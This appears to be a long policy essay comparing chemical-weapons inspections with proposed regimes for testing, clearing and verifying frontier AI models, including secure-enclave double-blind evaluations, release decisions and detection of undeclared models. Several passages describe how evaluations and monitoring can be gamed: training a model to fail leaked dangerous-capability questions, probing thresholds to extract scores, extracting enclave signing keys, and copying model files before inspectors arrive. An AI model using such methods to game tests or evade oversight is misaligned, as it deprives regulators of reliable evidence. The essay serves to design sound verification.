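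The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead. If the owner has rigged one set, the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing in each round, and about a 97% chance over five rounds. Researchers tested the idea in 2016 on metal cubes instead of warheads.

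### Two sets of secrets

In an AI test, both the developer and the tester have secrets to protect, whereas in a chemical inspection most of the secrets belong to the plant. The developer wants to protect its model weights, code and training methods, while the tester wants to protect its questions and how it scores the answers. A government tester may also use classified knowledge. If it asks a model to attack a particular weakness in a military network, anyone who reads the logs learns about the weakness.

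Questions also lose their value once a model has trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. This makes a model look better than it is in ordinary tests. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that had seen the questions could also train its model to fail them.

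Normally either the tester or the developer has to risk exposing its secrets. If the tester uses the developer's interface, the developer can read every question. If the developer hands over the weights, the tester could copy them or have them stolen. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but they depend on trust. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

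### A test inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory. Its chip can also sign a statement identifying the exact software running there. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so outsiders can check that the statement came from a genuine chip.

If a government laboratory tested Larkmoor's Heron this way, the process would look roughly like this:

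| Step | What Larkmoor learns | What the laboratory learns |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the test and on who gets the results | The kind of test | How to send questions to Heron |
| One side rents the machine, and both check the signed statement | Whether the agreed software is running | The same |
| Each side uploads its files in encrypted form | At most, the size of the question file | At most, the size of the model |
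| Each side reviews and approves the other's code | The laboratory's code, except hidden passages | Larkmoor's code, except hidden passages |
| The machine runs the test | Nothing | Nothing |
| The machine releases the results and shuts down | The score, if both sides agreed to this | The score, and Heron's answers if both sides agreed |

Hidden passages of code are a potential weakness, because code that nobody has read could copy the questions and send them out. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, software checks that these passages use only approved basic functions, none of which can send data. The side that rents the machine can turn it off but has no other privileges. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

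### Trials and costs

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial of this with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. In place of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the machine ran for only 71 seconds of that.

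In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the costs of a prototype by running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and comparing it with the same model on unprotected machines. The enclave couldn't use an AI chip, so they had to compress the model to fit it into memory.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | AI chip, uncompressed model |
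|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the AI chip. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the AI chip.) At this speed, a single cyber test with a budget of 100 million tokens would take about 21 months and cost $5,800. A compressed model's lower accuracy might also make it fail a dangerous task that the full version could do.

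Most of the extra cost came from not using an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected AI chip to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Engineers at NVIDIA, which makes such chips, put the slowdown from the protection at under 5%. The reports on OpenMined's two trials, in 2024 and 2026, both cite that figure, but neither includes a measurement of it.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, the non-profit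 that made the software coordinating the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

This was real progress, because the organisations trusted the system with material they wanted to protect. But their reports don't include scores, running times or costs. Flash-Lite is also a small model that ran on one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of traffic between them could reveal details of a model's design. The trial also involved only sending questions and collecting answers. For a cyber test, the practice network would have to be inside the protected system too.

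### What both sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing keys and writes the lowest-level software, some of which outsiders can't inspect. The design also assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't work together to break it.

In the 2026 trial, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the consequences. Google's own services signed and checked the statement of what software was running. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary, but it knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check it. The trial therefore protected Google's weights from AVERI more convincingly than it protected AVERI's questions from Google. Using another company's cloud would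 remove part of the problem.

Ordinary software errors can also undermine an enclave. WhatsApp uses similar hardware to process private messages with AI. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm's auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protections. An AI regulator should pay for a similar audit before relying on any such system.

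Physical access is a more serious threat. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from machines with protected Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with those keys could falsely certify that a machine was running the right software. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access. Scher and Thiergart had warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

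Running the same test on machines from different makers would make the result harder to fake, but the secrets would be exposed if any one machine failed. A single machine would be better, kept in a locked room that neither side could enter alone, with cameras and seals like those nuclear inspectors use. For classified questions, the room would need to be in a government building.

### Proofs that don't need special hardware

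Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need to trust chip makers. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights. But such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware, according to Schnabl and colleagues. They also don't keep the test questions secret from the developer, who normally has to read them to run the model and produce the proof.

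Another limit, described in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), is that some AI output can only be checked with an outside judgement or measurement, such as a laboratory test of an AI-designed drug. Earlier research found limits on how quickly anyone can verify such results, even when nothing has to stay secret. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same difficulty. A proof could show that Heron wrote a certain laboratory procedure, but a virologist would still have to judge whether the procedure would work.

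Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the work the developer had declared. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. The device would help show what a data centre is doing, but not how dangerous the resulting model is.

### Harmless answers that add up

Daley wants compliance evidence to be separated from all other information, which he calls "filterability". This would let the inspected party check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He had training runs in mind, but his standard is useful for release tests too.

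In some parts of a release test, the evidence an inspector needs can be separated from the developer's secrets. For example, an inspector who compares a model's fingerprints learns nothing about the weights. Heron's score is harder to separate, because the regulator needs it as evidence and Larkmoor's rivals would like to know it. If testers need to read Heron's reasoning or retrain it, a filter won't help much, and Larkmoor has to rely on confidentiality rules like the OPCW's.

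Daley also warns that answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Suppose a secure machine tells testers only whether Heron's success rate is above a given threshold. If they can choose a new threshold each time, they can halve the remaining range with every answer. Seven answers narrow the rate to within one percentage point, because seven halvings divide the range by 128. Test dates can also reveal how often a developer finishes a new model, especially when a rival combines them with data on electricity use and hiring.

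Testers can lose secrets this way too. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a developer privately entered 27 versions of a model in a public ranking and then published the best result. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would typically have been about two standard errors too high. A developer that wanted to look safe could instead submit the version that scored lowest for danger. With enough attempts, it could also learn, without seeing any of the questions, which changes lowered the score.

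Both sides can limit these leaks by fixing the thresholds and the number of attempts in advance. Daley recommends testing how much a system reveals when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Governments have tolerated a good deal of it when they wanted an agreement badly enough. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

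### A model clause

Nuclear safeguards agreements tell the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, quotes that wording. It's a good principle, but it doesn't tell a tester what to do with a transcript. A testing law could be more specific:

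1. The regulator and its testers may request only the information they need to judge what a model can do and whether its developer has followed the law. They may not record unrelated information that they come across.
2. The developer may classify its model files, code, training methods and unpublished results. The tester may classify its questions, its scoring methods and any government secrets it uses. Both use the same three levels, based on the damage a leak would cause.
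3. Neither side may use a classification to hide a violation or to keep a test result from the regulator.
4. Only named people who need classified information for their work may see it. The developer has 30 days to object before the regulator adds anyone to its standing list of testers. The regulator logs every access.
5. The tester may not copy the model's files. The developer may not read the tester's classified questions or the model's answers to them without the tester's consent, and may never use them for training.
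6. Before the test, both sides agree on the thresholds, the results that each will receive and the number of versions the developer may submit. Both may inspect a log of every result that leaves the test system.
7. The tester keeps the full record under seal for five years and then deletes it, unless an investigation is still open.
8. The duty of secrecy continues for five years after a person leaves the work. For material that could help someone cause serious harm, it has no end date.
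9. Anyone who suspects a leak must tell the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator must then warn the owner of the information and investigate. If its staff or contractors caused the leak, it must compensate the owner up to a limit set by law.
10. This clause does not prevent anyone from reporting a violation or a serious danger to an independent official with clearance to see the evidence.

Paragraph 5 makes misuse by testers harder to notice, because the developer can't read the model's answers and so can't tell whether someone is collecting them to train an imitation of the model. To limit this risk, the two sides could cap the number of answers. The tester would also have to run the live monitor that ends unsafe runs, since the developer couldn't read the answers being monitored.

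Paragraph 10 would have let the Douma inspectors take their objections to a cleared official instead of the press. It covers only such reports, so a tester who published dangerous questions would still break the law.

Paragraph 9 differs most from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international body with a small budget has good reason to refuse liability, because one large claim could stop its inspections. A national government can afford to pay, and liability would give it a reason to spend money on security. Liability still needs a limit, because a stolen frontier model could be worth more than the regulator's budget. Larkmoor might recover only part of its loss, but it would have a clearer right to compensation than a chemical company has against the OPCW or an American developer has under the June order.

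## Reporting the findings and deciding on release

After a test, someone has to report the results, and someone has to decide whether to release the model. OPCW inspectors only report results. If their report suggests that a country has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, other governments decide whether it has and what to do about it.

### From the plant to the Executive Council

Inspectors write a preliminary report at the plant, giving a factual account of what they did and which figures they checked. Once the company and its government have suggested corrections, the OPCW and the national authority each keep a signed copy, according to the UK government's guide. In The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. A final version usually follows within two weeks, and the company and the national authority can comment on that too.

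Inspectors often find small differences between a declaration and the plant. They mark each one according to how serious it is:

| Marking | Typical cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | A wrong address or product code | The company corrects its next declaration |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant, or production figures that are badly wrong | The company and its government correct and resubmit the declaration |
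| Uncertainty | Missing records or too little access, so inspectors can't rule out diversion or Schedule 1 production | Other members have reason to suspect a breach; a British company risks prosecution |

Under the treaty, the Director-General receives the final report within 30 days of the inspection, with any written comments from the government attached. If the report leaves something uncertain, the Director-General first asks the government to clarify it. If the government can't, or if the facts suggest a breach, the case goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments that decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The Council can ask the country to correct the problem by a deadline. It can also refer the case to the conference of all members, which can suspend a country's rights. In urgent and grave cases, the Council can refer the case to the United Nations.

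Syria's case went through most of these stages. In April 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare any chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and the conference suspended its rights the following April.

This division of labour protects the inspectors, who have to return to the same countries year after year. Governments would be warier of letting them in if they also delivered verdicts. The division also suits their training. A chemist can establish that four tonnes are missing, but deciding whether to punish a country for it involves diplomacy and law. The drawback is that governments may vote with their allies whatever the evidence. The two roles also overlap somewhat, since an inspector who records an "uncertainty" has already made a judgement with political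 consequences.

The OPCW normally classifies inspection reports as Protected and publishes mostly totals, so outsiders see little of what inspectors find. They can learn that Britain's five inspections in 2025 left no unresolved issues, but not which company had miscounted its stock.

### Who sees an AI test report

An AI testing law would have to settle the same points, though some of the answers should differ:

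| Question | OPCW inspection | Suggested rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full report? | The inspected government and the OPCW | The regulator and the developer, except for classified test questions |
| What does the public see? | Mostly totals | A summary for each model, no later than its release |
| Who may redact? | The company and its government suggest changes to the draft | The developer proposes cuts to the public version; an independent official settles disputes |
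| How long is there to reply? | Up to 24 hours for the draft, with another chance to comment on the final report | Five working days, with the reply attached |
| Who decides? | Member governments | A regulator separate from the testers |

The public should see more than it does in chemical inspections because millions of people may use the model, and businesses and other governments will rely on the result. The public summary should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that led Heron to complete a practice attack.

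Five days would give Larkmoor time to check long records of automated work. It could, for instance, point out that a test ran on the wrong version of Heron, but it shouldn't be able to retrain Heron in that time and replace the result. The regulator would need to see both the original finding and the reply.

Keeping testers out of the release decision also helps with AI, because a tester who knows that one more successful attack will stop a launch may feel pressure to stop looking. Separation won't remove that pressure, but it means testers have to defend only their findings. The regulator should explain its decision in writing, particularly if it clears a model that the testers were worried about.

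### Redaction and delay at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers already negotiate these points with the evaluators who work inside their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared losing trade secrets, though one source pointed out that information a company considers secret can also be evidence of risk.

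Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR, the non-profit evaluator with the deepest access, can publish without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The lack of a veto should also rule out indefinite delay, which would have the same effect as a veto.

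Under the agreements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are the most detailed in public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

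Apollo faces a tighter rule on what it learns from OpenAI's staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record showing the omission. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, much as chemical weapons inspectors can record a refusal to answer.

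The right to tell readers about redactions is the most worth copying into law of these terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. Readers of the redacted review could therefore tell how much they were taking on trust.

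That review also shows how much a public version can leave out. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but it left out the doubt about whether the speed-up had already passed two, which mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

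METR published both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report, and recommends the original to readers (METR, 2026). In the original, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A regulator should likewise keep the first version of a test report on file, because the changes made after a developer's comments can be as informative as the final text.

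### The order that took two models offline

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest American example of a government stopping access to a model, and it involved no clearance procedure. The department relied on export law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. It therefore didn't have to show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were too dangerous for Americans to use. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

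According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, the order followed a warning from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. That company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials had triggered the crackdown. He complains that the administration lifted the controls without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

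He also suspects unequal treatment, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. He supports the similarity with a comparison of coding ability, which can't show that the two models were equally easy to misuse. But because Commerce published neither a standard nor test results, nobody outside the government can check whether it had a good reason to treat them differently.

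A company in Anthropic's position also has limited recourse. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court. Congress wrote that exemption for trade in sensitive goods, where secrecy and speed matter. It is poorly suited to a decision that can remove a product from its home market overnight.

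### Proposals for a power to block

Stan reported that under the Senate draft, a developer could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They would also need to decide whether the model stays blocked while the case is open. A slow court could keep a safe model off the market until it was obsolete if the block stays, but lifting it could put a dangerous model in use before the judge had read the evidence. The best answer is probably to keep the block in place but require a ruling within a few weeks from a judge who can see classified test results.

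The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would instead require government-licensed private auditors to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This separates fact-finding from decision-making, as the OPCW does. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it, so a model that nobody reported would be released by default.

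Amodei proposes intervening earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposal would cover models that developers use only internally, but it would be harder to apply, because officials would sometimes have to judge the danger of a model that didn't exist yet.

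### Mandatory clearance and its critics

The case for mandatory clearance is that a developer should not decide for itself whether its product is too dangerous to sell. Sexton points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, whereas an AI developer can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for three months may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

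Critics worry first about delay. Developers release models every few months, while regulators can take years. Sexton notes that in 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europe and Asia had used for years. A fixed deadline would help, but only if the regulator had the staff to meet it. Sexton puts the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at $15 million a year and wants it raised to at least $100 million.

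The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic clearance could release a dangerous model, while an automatic block would let officials stop a safe one by doing nothing. One compromise is to clear the model automatically only if its testers found nothing close to the danger threshold.

Favouritism is a stronger objection, since an administration could use clearance to reward or punish companies. Officials can already do this without a clearance law, as the June episode shows. Published criteria, written reasons and access to a court would make favouritism easier to prove but wouldn't prevent it entirely, especially if the criteria stayed classified. Sexton suggests that private auditors could protect decisions from politics, but under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still make the final decision.

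Big developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He has a point, because Anthropic can afford tests that would strain a small competitor. Limiting the full test to the most capable models and paying for it from public funds would ease the burden on smaller firms. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on developers for their income could approve models without proper scrutiny. But voluntary testing doesn't prevent capture either, since the companies now negotiate the terms of their own tests.

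### When one flagged model in three is safe

Even a good test will stop some safe models. Suppose that 10% of the models submitted are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

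Of the 135 flagged models, 45 (one in three) are safe. The test rarely flags a safe model, but there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones. If only 1% of models were dangerous, about 85% of those flagged would be safe. If 30% were dangerous, about 11% of those flagged would be safe. Nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous, so a regulator can't tell from the test's accuracy alone what share of the models it blocks are safe.

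A two-in-three chance that a model is dangerous justifies holding it for a few weeks if releasing a dangerous model would do more than half as much harm as delaying a safe one. That chance is a poor basis for a permanent ban, so a flag should lead to a temporary block and a quick review.

The obvious review, repeating the test and blocking only models that fail twice, would block fewer safe models but release more dangerous ones. If the errors were independent, 81 dangerous models and about two safe ones would fail both times, so almost every block would be correct. But nine dangerous models that failed the first test would pass the second, raising the number missed from 10 to 19.

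A retest should therefore look for the reason Heron was flagged, rather than overrule the flag with a majority of passing results. If Heron completed a practice attack, reviewers should check whether the success was genuine and whether Heron had unrealistic help. If the flag came from a quiz score, they could test whether Heron helps people with practical tasks. A different team should run the retest with different tasks, because a badly designed question would flag the same safe model every time.

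Regulators would need a similar rule for resubmissions. A dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Before each new test, Larkmoor should have to explain what it changed, and the regulator should judge Heron on all its results.

Developers will appeal against blocks, but they have no reason to appeal when the regulator clears a dangerous model, as it would 10 times in this example. Testers should be able to ask for a second review in those cases, and the regulator needs the power to restrict a model after release. That power would come too late for an open model, because nobody can recall its files. Requiring open models to pass two independent tests may therefore be reasonable. It would cut the dangerous models missed from 10 to 1 in every 100, but raise the safe ones wrongly flagged from 45 to about 88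 in every 900.

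## Finding undeclared models and resolving suspicions

A regulator can test or block Heron because Larkmoor has declared it. If Larkmoor left Swift off its declaration, or sold a model without the required test, the regulator could not act until someone noticed. For such cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so.

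### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The accusing government sends a request to the Director-General and the Executive Council. Under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it must describe the site, the provisions it thinks the other country has broken and the information behind its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

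If the accused government used all the time the treaty allows, an inspection of an undeclared site would run like this:

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The OPCW tells the government which site it will inspect |
| 12 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | The government must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The government must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
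| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 120 | The inspectors must have access, 108 hours after landing |
| 204 | The inspection ends, after up to 84 hours, unless the government agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. The government can propose a wider boundary than the accuser requested, as long as it contains the whole requested area. The two sides then have 72 hours at the site to agree. If they fail, the government's boundary stands, but the government still has to let the inspectors into the area inside it. How much they see there depends on managed access. A declared plant has less time to prepare, because inspectors must reach it within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

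Exit monitoring is meant to stop the government from using the delay to empty the site. Inspectors photograph and log departing vehicles and can search them, though the government may cover unrelated secrets. They can take air and soil samples from a 50-metre band around the perimeter. But for the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to record what leaves, and for up to a day after that, the government may do the recording itself. Inspectors can never search people leaving the site or their private cars.

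### Why nobody has asked

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without requesting an inspection. Cuba had made accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

Tucker attributed the reluctance to politics, fear of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources. The last concern comes partly from the rules on evidence, since a request based on an intercepted phone call would warn the accused that someone was listening. An accuser also has to consider that if inspectors find no clear violation, the accused government could present the result as proof of its innocence. Tucker thought inspectors might find a pattern of discrepancies but were unlikely to find anything as clear as filled munitions. Asking quietly is less risky,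 and the treaty requires a member to answer another's request for clarification within 10 days.

Inspections also face practical problems. In the fictional case that 28 experts worked through at Tucker's workshop, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the destination could each seat only ten of them per flight. A team of 30 would now take up nearly a third of the OPCW's field force.

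The opposing view is that challenge inspections deter cheating even if nobody requests one, because a government that might receive inspectors at 12 hours' notice will hesitate to hide a weapons plant. This is hard to test, since nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start. But some officials already worried in 2002 that the right to request an inspection would lose credibility if it went unused, and nobody has used it in the 24 years since.

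Syria is evidence against relying on the threat of challenge inspections to deter violations. It kept undeclared weapons for more than a decade as a member of the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power backs the violator, as Russia backed Syria. The case is an imperfect test, because special decisions in 2013 had given inspectors other ways to reach undeclared sites. Still, several governments suspected a violation and chose not to request a challenge inspection, so the political repercussions of a request explain why none took place better than deterrence does.

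### Twelve years in Syria

Doubts about Syria's declaration arose early. Lennie Phillips, who led the OPCW's fact-finding mission there from 2015 to 2017, told the Security Council that the mission's investigations had made clear the Assad government had not declared everything, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues from 2014 onwards. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they had settled only seven by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved.

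The Assad government fell in December 2024, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites the following March. Samples they took in August 2025 from decaying, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. More samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons experts and collected documents. Phillips advised treating the experts' accounts with great scepticism, because the experts had misled inspectors for over ten years and had an interest in prolonging the work.

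In May 2026, 14 months after their visits began, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in Syria. The search took that long even though Syria's new government wanted the weapons found. Its officials knew little about the old programme, some sites were probably full of unexploded bombs, and fighting in the region had forced the inspectors to leave in March.

Evidence also disappeared while the government was cooperating. In January inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials traced the cylinders to a scrapyard, where the inspectors saw pieces that might have come from them.

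Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The search continues, and Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents by October, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (2026). In June France had warned the Security Council that the discoveries were only beginning to show how much Assad had hidden, according to UN News (2026).

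An AI regulator should expect a similar gap between suspicion and proof, even after a developer starts to cooperate.

### Traces of an undeclared model

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking those chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can split a training run. Inspectors could start now by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. These checks wouldn't catch chips that smugglers had diverted before the first count.

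The data centre could then keep a register of what its chips did and show that too little time was left over for a hidden training run. Suppose Larkmoor has 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second. In a year they could do about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly enough to train Heron once. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is too little to train a second Heron but enough to train almost four Swifts.

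The register could also be false. Inspectors could rerun some of the recorded work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted. Power records are easier to get and show whether the chips were busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what the chips were doing, especially if a government was trying to disguise it.

Employees may know about a small model that doesn't show up in chip records. Forty of Larkmoor's security staff use Swift. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 55%. If only five people knew, the chance would be about 10%. Real employees don't decide independently, since close colleagues may share loyalties or fears. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a regulator also needs a confidential channel and staff who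 can follow up a technical tip.

Interviews help when inspectors can compare the answers with records. If two engineers describe a security test that appears nowhere in the files, the inspectors know what to ask for next. They should interview people separately and early, before everyone has agreed on an explanation.

A hidden model's actions can also reveal its existence, as when the Hugging Face break-in exposed the hacking ability of an unreleased OpenAI model. Leaked files or internal messages may reveal one too, but a regulator would have to check that they were genuine.

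Skipped tests leave different clues. A real test uses chips, occupies staff and produces transcripts. If Larkmoor reported a two-week test of Heron but had no matching chip use, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Behaviour after release is weaker evidence. If customers got Heron to complete an attack that it had reportedly failed in testing, they might have had better tools or made more attempts than the testers.

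### Six layers, three of them available

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. Each would eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat who defeated one would still face the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Partly; some features are common but not secure enough |
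| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Trusted computers rerun samples of declared work, and sensor readings show whether it accounts for all the chip use | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Yes |
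| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Yes |

The three usable layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing and interviews could easily fail together, because a few loyal employees who would never report a hidden model might also lie about it convincingly. Intelligence depends less on the developer's staff, but it is harder for other countries to check and may be impossible to show to a court.

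The scheme also covers only large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of chips for several months. Larkmoor's 10,000 chips could train Swift in under five days. To find small derived models, a regulator would have to rely mainly on people and on records of how developers use their larger models.

### Copying a model takes minutes

A challenge inspection can take eight and a half days from notice to departure. If Heron's files totaled two terabytes, Larkmoor could copy them or post them on a public website in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. It could make more than 25 copies in the 12 hours before the inspectors landed.

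Logging vehicles would achieve little, since an employee could carry the files out on a drive in a pocket. Inspectors would instead have to monitor network traffic, starting before the developer knew they were coming. Scher and Thiergart suggest security measures that prevent a model's files from leaving the data centre. One option is to restrict the connection so that it can carry the model's answers but is too slow for a training run spread over several sites. This would also delay anyone copying the files.

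Inspectors who arrive late may still work out what happened. A deleted model leaves no residue like the chemicals in Syria's buried barrels, but the cloud provider may have records of the chips that trained it and the electricity they used. Those records would show that Larkmoor had trained a large model, but not what the model could do. Daley argues that a system that detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training and a rapid challenge procedure.

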